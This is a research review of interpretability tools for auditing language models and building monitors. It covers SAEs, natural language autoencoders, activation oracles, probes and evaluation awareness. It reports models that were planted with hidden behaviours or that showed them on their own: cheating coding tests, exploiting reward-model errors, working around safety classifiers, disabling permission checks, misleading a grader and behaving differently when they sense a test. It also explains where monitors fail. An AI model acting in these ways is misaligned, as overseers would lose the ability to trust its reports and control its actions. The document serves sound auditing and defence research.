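The SAE tool used an SAE that Goodfire had released for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers ran 50 general prompts through the target model and recorded the 50 most active features on each token. A language model then judged whether each token's features had a common theme, and the researchers discarded the tokens whose features didn't. The tool provided little benefit on any of the four kinds of model.

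The SAE did help in one case. Some of the models are sceptical of AI regulation when a user asks about specific legislation. In one version, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But text completion and prefilling, both with the helper, each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, and activation oracles, which describe activations in words, succeeded in 14. This model was one of the 12 on which the researchers had developed their tools, so the SAE's result may be better than on an unfamiliar model.

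### Why good evidence may not help the agent

The tools often produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them in isolation, but the agent did no better with them. Sheshadri and colleagues give three explanations for this gap.

Agents often didn't use the tool they were given, or used it badly. In two-thirds of the runs with text completion but no helper, the agent never used the tool. Agents with prefilling tended to start the target's answer with words it would probably have used anyway. The helper versions overcame these problems by generating a wide range of prompts automatically, which accounts for much of their advantage.

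Tools also distracted agents from better strategies. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, the agent used its questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped agents find models that agree with users even when the users are wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but agents with summaries found models that withhold information to protect animals less often (37 of 64 runs, down from 60). Honesty steering caused a related problem, because steered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour.

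Agents didn't always reach the right hypothesis, even when they had relevant evidence and paid attention to it. In one planted behaviour, the model writes programs that give the expected answers to a set of tests without solving the problem. The SAE tool listed a directly relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents responded with general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour. The hypothesis that the model cheats on coding tests would have been simple to test, but cheating did not appear in the feature's description.

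The last explanation is the most troubling for SAE-based audits. Better software can run a tool more often or filter out more noise, but a feature name usually gives only a topic, and an auditor has to work out what the model does in relation to that topic. The toxic persona feature was easier to interpret because Wang and colleagues already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain.

### How the target's training changes the result

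How the researchers trained a target model affected the agent's success as much as the choice of tool did. Across tools, the agent did best on models that had learned their behaviours from invented documents and had the milder training against confession, finding the behaviours in 51.3% of runs. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter training.

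The best tool, text completion with the helper, owed its lead mainly to the models trained on documents. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those with milder training against confession and 82.6% of runs on those with stricter training. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about itself is likely to produce similar documents when it continues raw text, so this tool happened to suit that training method.

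White-box tools followed a similar pattern. On the easiest models, their average success rate was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They barely changed the success rate on models that were trained on conversations and given the milder training against confession. On both kinds of model with the stricter training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. On the hardest models, no tool of any kind improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of these models a model with naturally occurring misbehaviour would most resemble.

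The test's design limits what we can conclude about SAEs. General prompts may never bring up the subject that triggers a behaviour, which would leave the relevant features inactive. The SAE tool also examined only the target model, not the original Llama, so AuditBench did not test the kind of comparison used to find the toxic persona feature. When Minder and colleagues gave an agent the activations from before and after fine-tuning, it identified the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the models.

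That success may depend on the behaviours having been planted. Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's representations, but misbehaviour that develops during ordinary training could be spread more widely. Another limitation is that the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, was well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may benefit more from the same tools.

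### Features in system cards

When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card describing the tests it ran. Nobody plants behaviours in the model for these tests. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tried using SAE features to investigate the model's behaviour. It also used attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output.

By April, Anthropic was monitoring activations on a large scale in transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning. It also examined the internal representations involved in the model's destructive actions, including features for "transgressive action". According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the system card, the SAE read a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features included "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over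 moral wrongdoing".

Anthropic used gradients to find out which features mattered for a particular action. In general, this method estimates a feature's effect as

*f*ᵢ × ∂*A*/∂*f*ᵢ

where *A* is, for example, the log probability that the model takes the action. This is much cheaper than switching off each feature in turn. It is only an approximation, so researchers normally confirm the most important features by steering.

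In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Anthropic could see the actions in ordinary tests, but the internal evidence is relevant to why they happened. The reason matters because clearer instructions might prevent a misunderstanding but would do less to stop a model that knows it shouldn't take an action. However, a feature for wrongdoing could also be active simply because the situation involves a forbidden action, so its activity alone can't show that the model knew it was doing wrong.

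Behavioural tests and ordinary monitoring still uncover most of the misbehaviour these documents report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or started other agents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic found these in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked while monitoring its own use of the model. The system card's analysis of the model's internals appears in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is.

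The reliability of tests is in question because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and their output doesn't always mention it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) included experiments that inhibited the model's internal representations of being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, recounts that Anthropic repeated this kind of experiment on Opus 4.6. Inhibiting these representations modestly increased some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere.

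Opus 4.6 may therefore be somewhat more willing to help with misuse in everyday settings than its test results suggest. Anthropic also considered the more reassuring explanation that asking "is this a test?" is part of how the model recognises misuse, and that it would do the same with real users. The intervention reduced how often the model mentioned being tested, but thezvi reports that it generally had little effect on awareness that the model did not put into words.

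For Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest of these models, Anthropic had an AI investigator with interpretability tools review every transcript from its automated behavioural audit. A second model then scored, from 1 to 10, the evidence that the target model had internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means the evidence linked this awareness to a specific choice the target made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

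These percentages depend on a language model's interpretation of internal evidence, the step where many AuditBench agents failed. They also don't show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse. cheema criticises the system card for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The criticism is fair, because recognising a test undermines the audit if the model then behaves better, but not if it behaves as usual. Inhibiting the representations of being tested and rerunning the same scenarios, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6, would give at least a rough estimate.

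## Methods that describe activations in words

SAE features often gave the AuditBench agents only a topic. Three newer methods dispense with features and describe an activation in ordinary words.

| Method | Input | Training | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | one activation | rebuilding activations from descriptions of them | a few short paragraphs |
| Activation oracle | one or more activations and a question | about a million examples with known answers | an answer |
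| Jacobian Lens | one activation | none, only an average over 1,000 prompts | a ranked list of words |

A natural language autoencoder suits open-ended discovery, because nobody has to suggest what to look for. An activation oracle needs a targeted question. The Jacobian Lens suits both open-ended and targeted searches, since a researcher can read the whole list of words or follow the score of one chosen word.

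### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the first of these methods at Anthropic in May 2026. They train two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, reads an activation as if it were a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and outputs an estimate of the activation. If *x* is the activation and *x̂* the estimate, training reduces the average of

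‖*x* − *x̂*‖²

This is the same squared error as in SAE training, but the information has to pass through a few paragraphs of text instead of a few active features.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction more likely. It can't learn by regression because its output consists of separate words, which don't change gradually as its weights change.

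To measure progress, the researchers use the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) / (average of ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²)

where *x̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned *x̄* would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

This objective doesn't require readable text, and in some early experiments the descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose. To prevent this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise snippets of text, focusing on whatever a language model would need to predict the next words. They then trained the verbaliser to write these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet. This first stage gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet lost a roughly similar amount of information, although the models and layers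 differ.

The two copies could still have developed a private code inside normal-looking sentences. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor was relying mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

### What the descriptions led to

The descriptions have some causal connection to what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6, like the older model in the rhyming example, represents "rabbit" at the end of a couplet's first line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. This worked about half the time, and the most common new rhymes were "mouse" and "house".

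Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the change may simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers much more often. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt.

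The most useful discovery concerned early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it, sometimes before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This made the researchers suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data. They doubt anyone would have thought to ask about the user's native language at the start.

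They also repeated Anthropic's auditing game with an AI agent as the auditor. The agent audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The habits had a common cause. Invented documents in the model's training data described errors that reward models supposedly make when they score answers, and the model had learned to exploit those errors. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents without access to the training data found this cause 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder. Without one, they found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for individual habits but none for reward-model bias.

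Even the better agents failed at least 85% of the time, despite having some help. The researchers chose a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual habits but not their cause, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to use. The verbaliser also started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented documents. This makes the result weaker evidence that the descriptions came from the activation rather than the verbaliser's memory, though the difference may not matter to an auditor looking for leads. When agents could search only the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, they often found them almost at once, and the descriptions didn't help further. When agents had all the training data, they searched mainly the data from later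 stages of training, and the descriptions raised their success rate.

### False statements

Descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model just read. For example, one description for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions of ordinary text into separate claims and check each against the original. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore read descriptions for repeated themes and look for independent evidence before trusting them.

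In principle, the reconstructor could help identify false claims, because a claim with no basis in the activation shouldn't improve the reconstruction. Deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to verify individual claims. Deleting false claims also increased the error more when they were related to the passage.

This fits the objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the right activation, not that the description is true. If someone tells you to look for the woman with the umbrella, you may find the right person even if she is carrying a walking stick. Similarly, naming a wrong but related chronicle can direct the reconstructor to activations about Korean history. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also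 judges each claim separately instead of scoring descriptions as a whole.

More training does not seem to solve the problem, based on two studies that used different models and measures. In Anthropic's experiments, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details became more common during training on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour.

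Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the claims considerably more accurate. When they did it throughout training, false claims fell mainly because the descriptions became vague. They also found that the ability to describe how the model might have solved a maths problem and the ability to date a passage of prose both improved early in training, then declined while reconstruction kept improving. Training may replace details that matter to an auditor with details that contribute more to the reconstruction.

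Checking against the original text also can't verify claims about the model's reasoning. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro despite an instruction not to, then added a line to its script saying it had used none. The descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead a grader. That would be valuable to know if true, but the model's output never mentioned it, so the transcript alone isn't enough to tell.

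Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested explanations of behaviour by editing prompts. They counted a claim that an edit matters as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. According to Bazzani and Mossing, several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, predicted these outcomes no better than a method that read only the transcript.

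### Unspoken evaluation awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues estimated how often Opus 4.6 recognised tests by choosing 50 random tokens from each response and generating a description of the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a language model judged that any of its descriptions referred to a test.

By this measure, the model was aware of being tested in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure was 16% in a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned being tested there. It was below 1% in real conversations on Claude's website, from users who had agreed to let their data be used in training. It was 4% (2 of 50) in Anthropic's internal coding sessions, and both of those sessions were about designing evaluations. The figure exceeded 5% on ten of 16 tests, and on seven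 of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the measure on all six tests, and steering away lowered it. They also rewrote prompts from 11 tests to sound more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several changes were small enough to be noise.

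These checks support comparisons between groups of transcripts better than judgments about individual transcripts. A transcript counts as aware if even one of its descriptions refers to a test, so if one description in 1,000 did so wrongly, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware through error alone. The measure can also miss clear cases. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, its responses referred to being tested more often than the descriptions did. Sampling only 50 tokens from a long response explains part of this gap, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the model's remarks about being tested did not refer to a test. The researchers warn against treating the percentages as absolute rates.

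The method also takes too much compute to run on everything a model does. At 500 tokens per description, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens, while a linear probe needs only one weighted sum per token. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the compute needed by describing the average of several neighbouring activations. Averaging made it easier to detect information that a model had invented over a long span, but harder to recover a secret word that appeared mostly in the description of a single token.

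### Questions to an activation oracle

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions about activations. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation *v* from the target model to the oracle's own early-layer activation *h*:

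*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖

This gives the added part the same length as *h*, so the oracle can read activations from different layers, or the difference between two models' activations, without further adjustment.

The training set has about a million examples. Some are questions about the hidden instructions a chatbot has received, and others are yes-or-no questions about texts with known labels. In the largest group, the oracle must predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations it receives, which requires only unlabeled text. Training a model with 8 billion parameters took 10 hours on one high-end chip.

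Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that hide something. In one test, a model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, where the model secretly follows an encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%. The oracle's training included no activations from fine-tuned models, so these results show that it can generalise to them. But the researchers acknowledge that oracles often guess wrongly, and that their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty.

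In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) had much less success on models without planted secrets. On one set of reasoning problems, 49.4% of the oracle's answers were vague or generic, such as a statement that the model was uncertain about its calculations. More specific answers could be badly wrong. For example, during a problem about arranging plates, the oracle answered that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA".

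An oracle's correct answers can also be misleading. Much of its training consists of predicting nearby words, so it can recover the text around an activation and answer from that text, a problem known as text inversion. A person could get the same information by reading the transcript. The oracle is also a capable language model, so it may be able to answer without using the activation at all.

Jakkli and colleagues designed three tests where recovering the text would not help:

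- The oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. It kept giving the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, when the true answers included −8,369 and 909.
- It had to tell whether a user's stated preference had changed the model's answer. Its AUROC was at most 0.60. A linear probe scored 0.77, but on its own training data, so that figure is probably too high.
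- It had to tell whether a problem lacked necessary information. The researchers compared identical passages of reasoning after a complete prompt and after an incomplete one. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases.

The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, describes performance on all three as at or near chance. The tests were small, and Jakkli and colleagues accept that they may have used the oracles badly. They also report some successes, such as the oracle detecting a very weak pirate persona, added by steering, before it was visible in the text. Planted secrets may be similarly easy to read, which would explain why the original tests went better.

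Balasubramanian and Feizi (*Retrieval is Enough*, 2026) asked whether oracles reveal anything that a search can't. They stored 26 million activations with the text around each one, and had an AI agent look up the stored activations most similar to the one under study. In identifying secret words, with related guesses counted as correct, the oracle scored 80%, the search 73% and an SAE 51%.

The methods were also compared on how well they detect ten named concepts. For the search method, the agent wrote 25 pairs of sentences for each concept and used the difference between their average activations as a detector.

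| Method | AUROC, all negatives | AUROC, closely related negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.892 | 0.856 |
| Activation oracle | 0.877 | 0.756 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.704 | 0.693 |

The oracle did almost as well as the simple direction except when the negative examples resembled the positive ones, which suggests that it relied partly on superficial cues.

Some of these faults may come from the training data. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with both the questions and the word-prediction task, and proposes using better conversations and activations from several layers. Asking questions may also cause problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording the questions shifted their oracles' scores by as much as 10 percentage points. They also argue that a question gives the oracle material for a false answer.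 If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, a "yes" may be only a plausible guess, whereas an unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence.

### Words the model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use the model's own output step instead of training another model to write descriptions. This step turns the final-layer activation into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Activations from earlier layers have a different format, so the researchers first estimate how a small change in an earlier activation would affect the final layer.

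For one prompt, the Jacobian is the table of these effects: each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final-layer activation changes as one number in the earlier activation changes. The researchers average this table over 1,000 prompts, including effects on later tokens as well as the current one. If *J* is the average for a layer and *W* the model's output weights, the lens gives an activation *x* the word scores

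softmax(*W* · norm(*Jx*))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns the results into probabilities. A single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever was happening in that prompt, and averaging isolates the tendency. An older method, the logit lens, applies *W* directly without *J*. It gives similar results in the last few layers but works less well in earlier ones.

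A researcher can follow one word, such as "fake", by taking its row *w* of *WJ* and calculating *w*·*x*. This calculation has the same form as a linear probe, but the weights come from the model's derivatives instead of labelled examples.

The lens can reveal intermediate steps. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think about 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" appeared in the lens, then "seven" in later layers. These directions also affect what the model reports. When asked to think of a sport, the model silently chose soccer, but after the researchers swapped its "soccer" direction for "rugby", it answered "rugby". In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared, and suppressing those directions could make the model misbehave in ways it otherwise had not.

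The lens misses a lot, however. It covers only concepts with a single-token name, and its readings in the first third of the layers are mostly noise. A few lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of an activation's variance. The model can also use information without a word for it appearing in the lens. For example, Sonnet 4.5 correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked when the events took place. If "test" is absent from the lens's list, the model may still be responding to signs that it is being tested.

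### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Asking a model whether it is being tested doesn't reveal whether it had noticed before the question, and counting its spontaneous remarks about being tested isn't enough either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the rate of spontaneous remarks was lower for Opus 4.6, at 2.3% compared with 11.0%.

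To get a label for each prompt, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test. They first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that does this. They then trained it to stop discussing tests or the marker in its reasoning but keep using the marker in its answers.

The marker's frequency depended strongly on whether the model was told that it was being evaluated. On HarmBench, the marker appeared in 5.0% of answers normally, 94.3% when the system prompt said that this was an evaluation, and none when the prompt said that it wasn't. Without these hints, it appeared mostly on exam-like questions, including in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test. It was slightly less common where the original model remarked on a request's hidden purpose. The marker is therefore a better label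 for recognising an exam than for suspecting a safety test, and it may be missing from some answers where the model recognised a safety test.

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the marker from the activations that preceded it. They built 10 linear probes, 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian Lens, and an activation oracle, all using the original model, so that none could learn what the marker meant. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each method, measured just before the model began reasoning.

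| Dataset | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

No method was reliable across the datasets, and on Triggers all three were close to chance. The medians overstate performance because each comes from the best of many versions, selected with knowledge of the results. BBH also contained a shortcut, since every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the marker with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians would fall to 0.527 for the probe, 0.657 for the lens and 0.562 for the oracle.

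The probes' failure matters because they were supervised, although their labels described something other than unspoken awareness. Four were trained on contrasting prompts that openly stated whether the model was talking to a user or an evaluator. The other six, including the best one, were trained on reasoning in which the original model had said it might be in a test. A probe trained on the marker itself might do much better, but an ordinary model doesn't provide such a label. The advantage of supervised probes in earlier comparisons depended on having examples of the concept the monitor had to detect.

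A direction can influence a behaviour without being a good detector of it. Steering with the direction from one of the probes raised the marker rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and reversing the direction lowered it to 0.2%. But as a detector, the same probe had an AUROC below 0.5 on three of the four datasets. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' steering checks likewise show that the descriptions respond to a representation of being tested, but not that they identify the individual transcripts in which the model recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders or SAEs on the marked answers, and their results come from a single model.

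## Turning a discovered feature into a monitor

A discovered feature gives developers a starting point for detecting one concept, but they still have to build a monitor that detects it reliably. There are four main ways to do this.

| Route | Labels needed | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a threshold on the feature | none for training, some for testing | an SAE, if no public one fits the model | misses every case where the feature is inactive |
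| Label examples found through the feature, then train a probe | a few hundred examples or more | labelling and testing | can inherit the feature's blind spots |
| Build the concept in | a label for every chosen concept on every example | annotation, and sometimes a new model | covers only concepts chosen in advance |
| Remove irrelevant features from a classifier | only the labels that trained the classifier | SAEs for several parts of the model, and a person's time | depends on a person recognising what is irrelevant |

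### A threshold on the feature itself

The quickest monitor to build raises an alarm whenever the feature's value exceeds a threshold. It requires no training labels, but developers still need harmless conversations to set the threshold and real cases to measure recall. It can also take very little compute to run. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, calculating a feature's value requires only that feature's weights, so the monitor computes one weighted sum per token, as a linear probe does. With a TopK SAE, the monitor has to compute every feature to determine whether the chosen one is among the *k* largest.

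If a feature is active on only 60% of real cases of the concept, recall can't exceed 60%, even with the threshold at zero. Absorption and overly narrow features both lower this limit. Without the sparsity step, the feature is a linear probe, and a probe trained on labelled examples will usually be better.

A more suitable SAE improves detection. When Smith and colleagues fine-tuned SAEs on conversations, the best single feature for detecting harmful intent sometimes came close to the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, but they needed labelled prompts to identify that feature.

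A feature can also work well for testing a model but poorly for monitoring conversations. The toxic persona feature separated misaligned models from aligned ones by its average activation over many answers. Averaging smooths out the variation between answers, but a monitor has to classify each conversation separately.

### Using the feature to find examples

In the second route, the developers use the feature to collect examples, then train a probe on the raw activations to detect the concept. A hypothetical example shows the steps.

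Suppose a company compares a new version of its chatbot with the old one and finds a feature that is more active in the new version. Its automatically generated description is "farewells". The texts that activate it most strongly are scenes from novels in which one character begs another to stay. In the chatbot's conversations, the feature is active when a user says goodbye and the chatbot replies that it will be lonely.

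The developers first define the concept without referring to the feature. A reply counts if it uses guilt, worry or curiosity to keep a user talking after they have said they want to stop. An ordinary closing question, such as whether to save a document, doesn't count.

Next the developers need labelled examples. The feature's main contribution to the monitor is reducing how many conversations they have to read to find them. Say the chatbot has a million conversations a day and 2,000 of them (0.2%) contain this kind of pressure. The developers would have to read about 100,000 randomly chosen conversations to find 200 examples. If 40% of the conversations where the feature is strongly active are real cases, they would have to read only about 500 of those.

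The 300 false leads among those 500 are also useful, as negative examples. If the feature were active on every positive example and no negative one, a probe could separate the training data perfectly just by copying the feature. Negative examples that activate the feature, such as sad stories a user asked for, force the probe to learn what distinguishes them from the positive examples. The developers also add random conversations as negatives.

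A language model can do most of the labelling if people check its work. To train their cyber-misuse monitor, Alfano and colleagues used a language model to divide conversations into passages and label over a million of them by answering a fixed set of policy questions. When an answer was uncertain, the model could follow both branches, and a passage stayed unlabelled unless every branch led to the same verdict. Each passage had its own label, so a refusal didn't count as harmful just because it followed a harmful request.

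Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire used a similar approach in *Features as Rewards* to detect false claims in a model's answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims and checked them with web searches. The researchers then trained one probe to locate claims and another to estimate whether each was false, and found that reliable detection required both steps. They also trained probes to grade the model's attempts to correct itself. Grading with these probes cost about a ninetieth as much as with the original grader.

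Training the probe is easy compared with labelling. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes software for running probes inside a live model, includes an example that took about four minutes on a laptop. The resulting probes separated toxic comments from harmless ones only moderately well, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.85.

The company now tests its probe on new conversations that it didn't find using the feature. These come from a later week, another product and other languages, and from sources that contributed no training data.

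### Setting the threshold and looking for missed cases

Suppose the company's reviewers can handle 1,000 false alarms a day. With almost a million harmless conversations, that allows a false positive rate of 0.1%. Gao gives a procedure for choosing a threshold that meets such a limit. The developers rank harmless examples from highest to lowest score and set the threshold at the score of the *r*th example. They use the largest *r* for which they can be confident, usually at the 95% level, that the true rate is within the limit.

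The developers draw 20,000 random conversations and rank them by score. About 40 will be real cases, mostly near the top, and counting them as harmless would push the threshold too high. So they read down from the top, discarding real cases, until they reach the 13th harmless conversation. They set the threshold at its score, which leaves 12 harmless conversations above it, or 0.06% of the sample.

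They set the threshold at the 13th-highest harmless score to allow for chance. If the true rate were 0.1%, the sample would contain about 20 harmless conversations above the threshold, with only a 4% chance of 12 or fewer. With the 14th-highest score, the corresponding chance would be about 7%. They could certify the same rate with a sample of 3,000, but only by setting the threshold at the highest harmless score, which would probably miss more real cases.

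If recall at this threshold is 70%, the monitor catches 1,400 real cases a day, with up to about 1,000 false alarms, and misses 600. Those 600 are hard to find among the roughly 998,000 conversations that raised no alarm. A random sample of 5,000 of these conversations would contain about three missed cases. Even if the sample contained none, there could still be nearly 600 missed cases a day.

A better search uses a criterion independent of both the feature and the probe. In every real case, the user has said they want to stop, so the developers search users' messages for phrases such as "I have to go", in several languages. Suppose this finds 30,000 conversations that raised no alarm, including nearly all the missed cases. About 2% of them would be real cases, so reading 1,000 would turn up about 20.

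Many of these might be replies such as "Before you go, there's something in your results you should know." They rely on curiosity, while the original feature responds to pleading, so no search based on that feature could have found them. The developers add them to the training data, retrain the probe and set a new threshold using new conversations. This search still misses users who leave without using any of the expected phrases, but complaints may reveal some of them.

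### What current monitors cost and miss

Developers who publish details of their monitors mostly start from known dangers and train probes on labelled examples of them, without using a discovered feature. Rakuten's deployed detector does use SAE features, but it detects types of personal data that its developers chose in advance.

Kramár and colleagues had security experts select and label the short attack prompts and similar harmless questions for Google DeepMind's cyberattack probes. The figures below come from the research versions of the probes, not the ones that run in Gemini.

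| Classifier | Harmless coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a prompt | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |

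The weighted error combines these with other tests and gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. The simple linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so a short harmful request barely changes the result when it sits among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The selected probe instead averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Kramár and colleagues also got an attention probe to handle long prompts by training it on them, but this increased the training compute 22-fold.

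The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. It still makes too many errors to be used alone on a rare target, so Kramár and colleagues combined it with a language model in a cascade. The cascade uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends all other prompts to the language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Flash alone. They estimate that a cascade can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide. Every method in the study failed on some adversarial prompts.

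Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) calculates how much less computation a linear probe needs than a separate language model. A probe on all 46 layers of a model, with 4,096 numbers per layer, needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377,000, while a separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. In the paper's tests on requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, such probes were competitive with fine-tuned language models when thresholds were set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of real conversations.

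At Reflection AI, Alfano and colleagues' probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a large language model that read only the text. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and updates a running summary of the conversation at every token. With 64 users at once and an extra chip for the probe, it reduced the monitored model's output speed by 0.6%.

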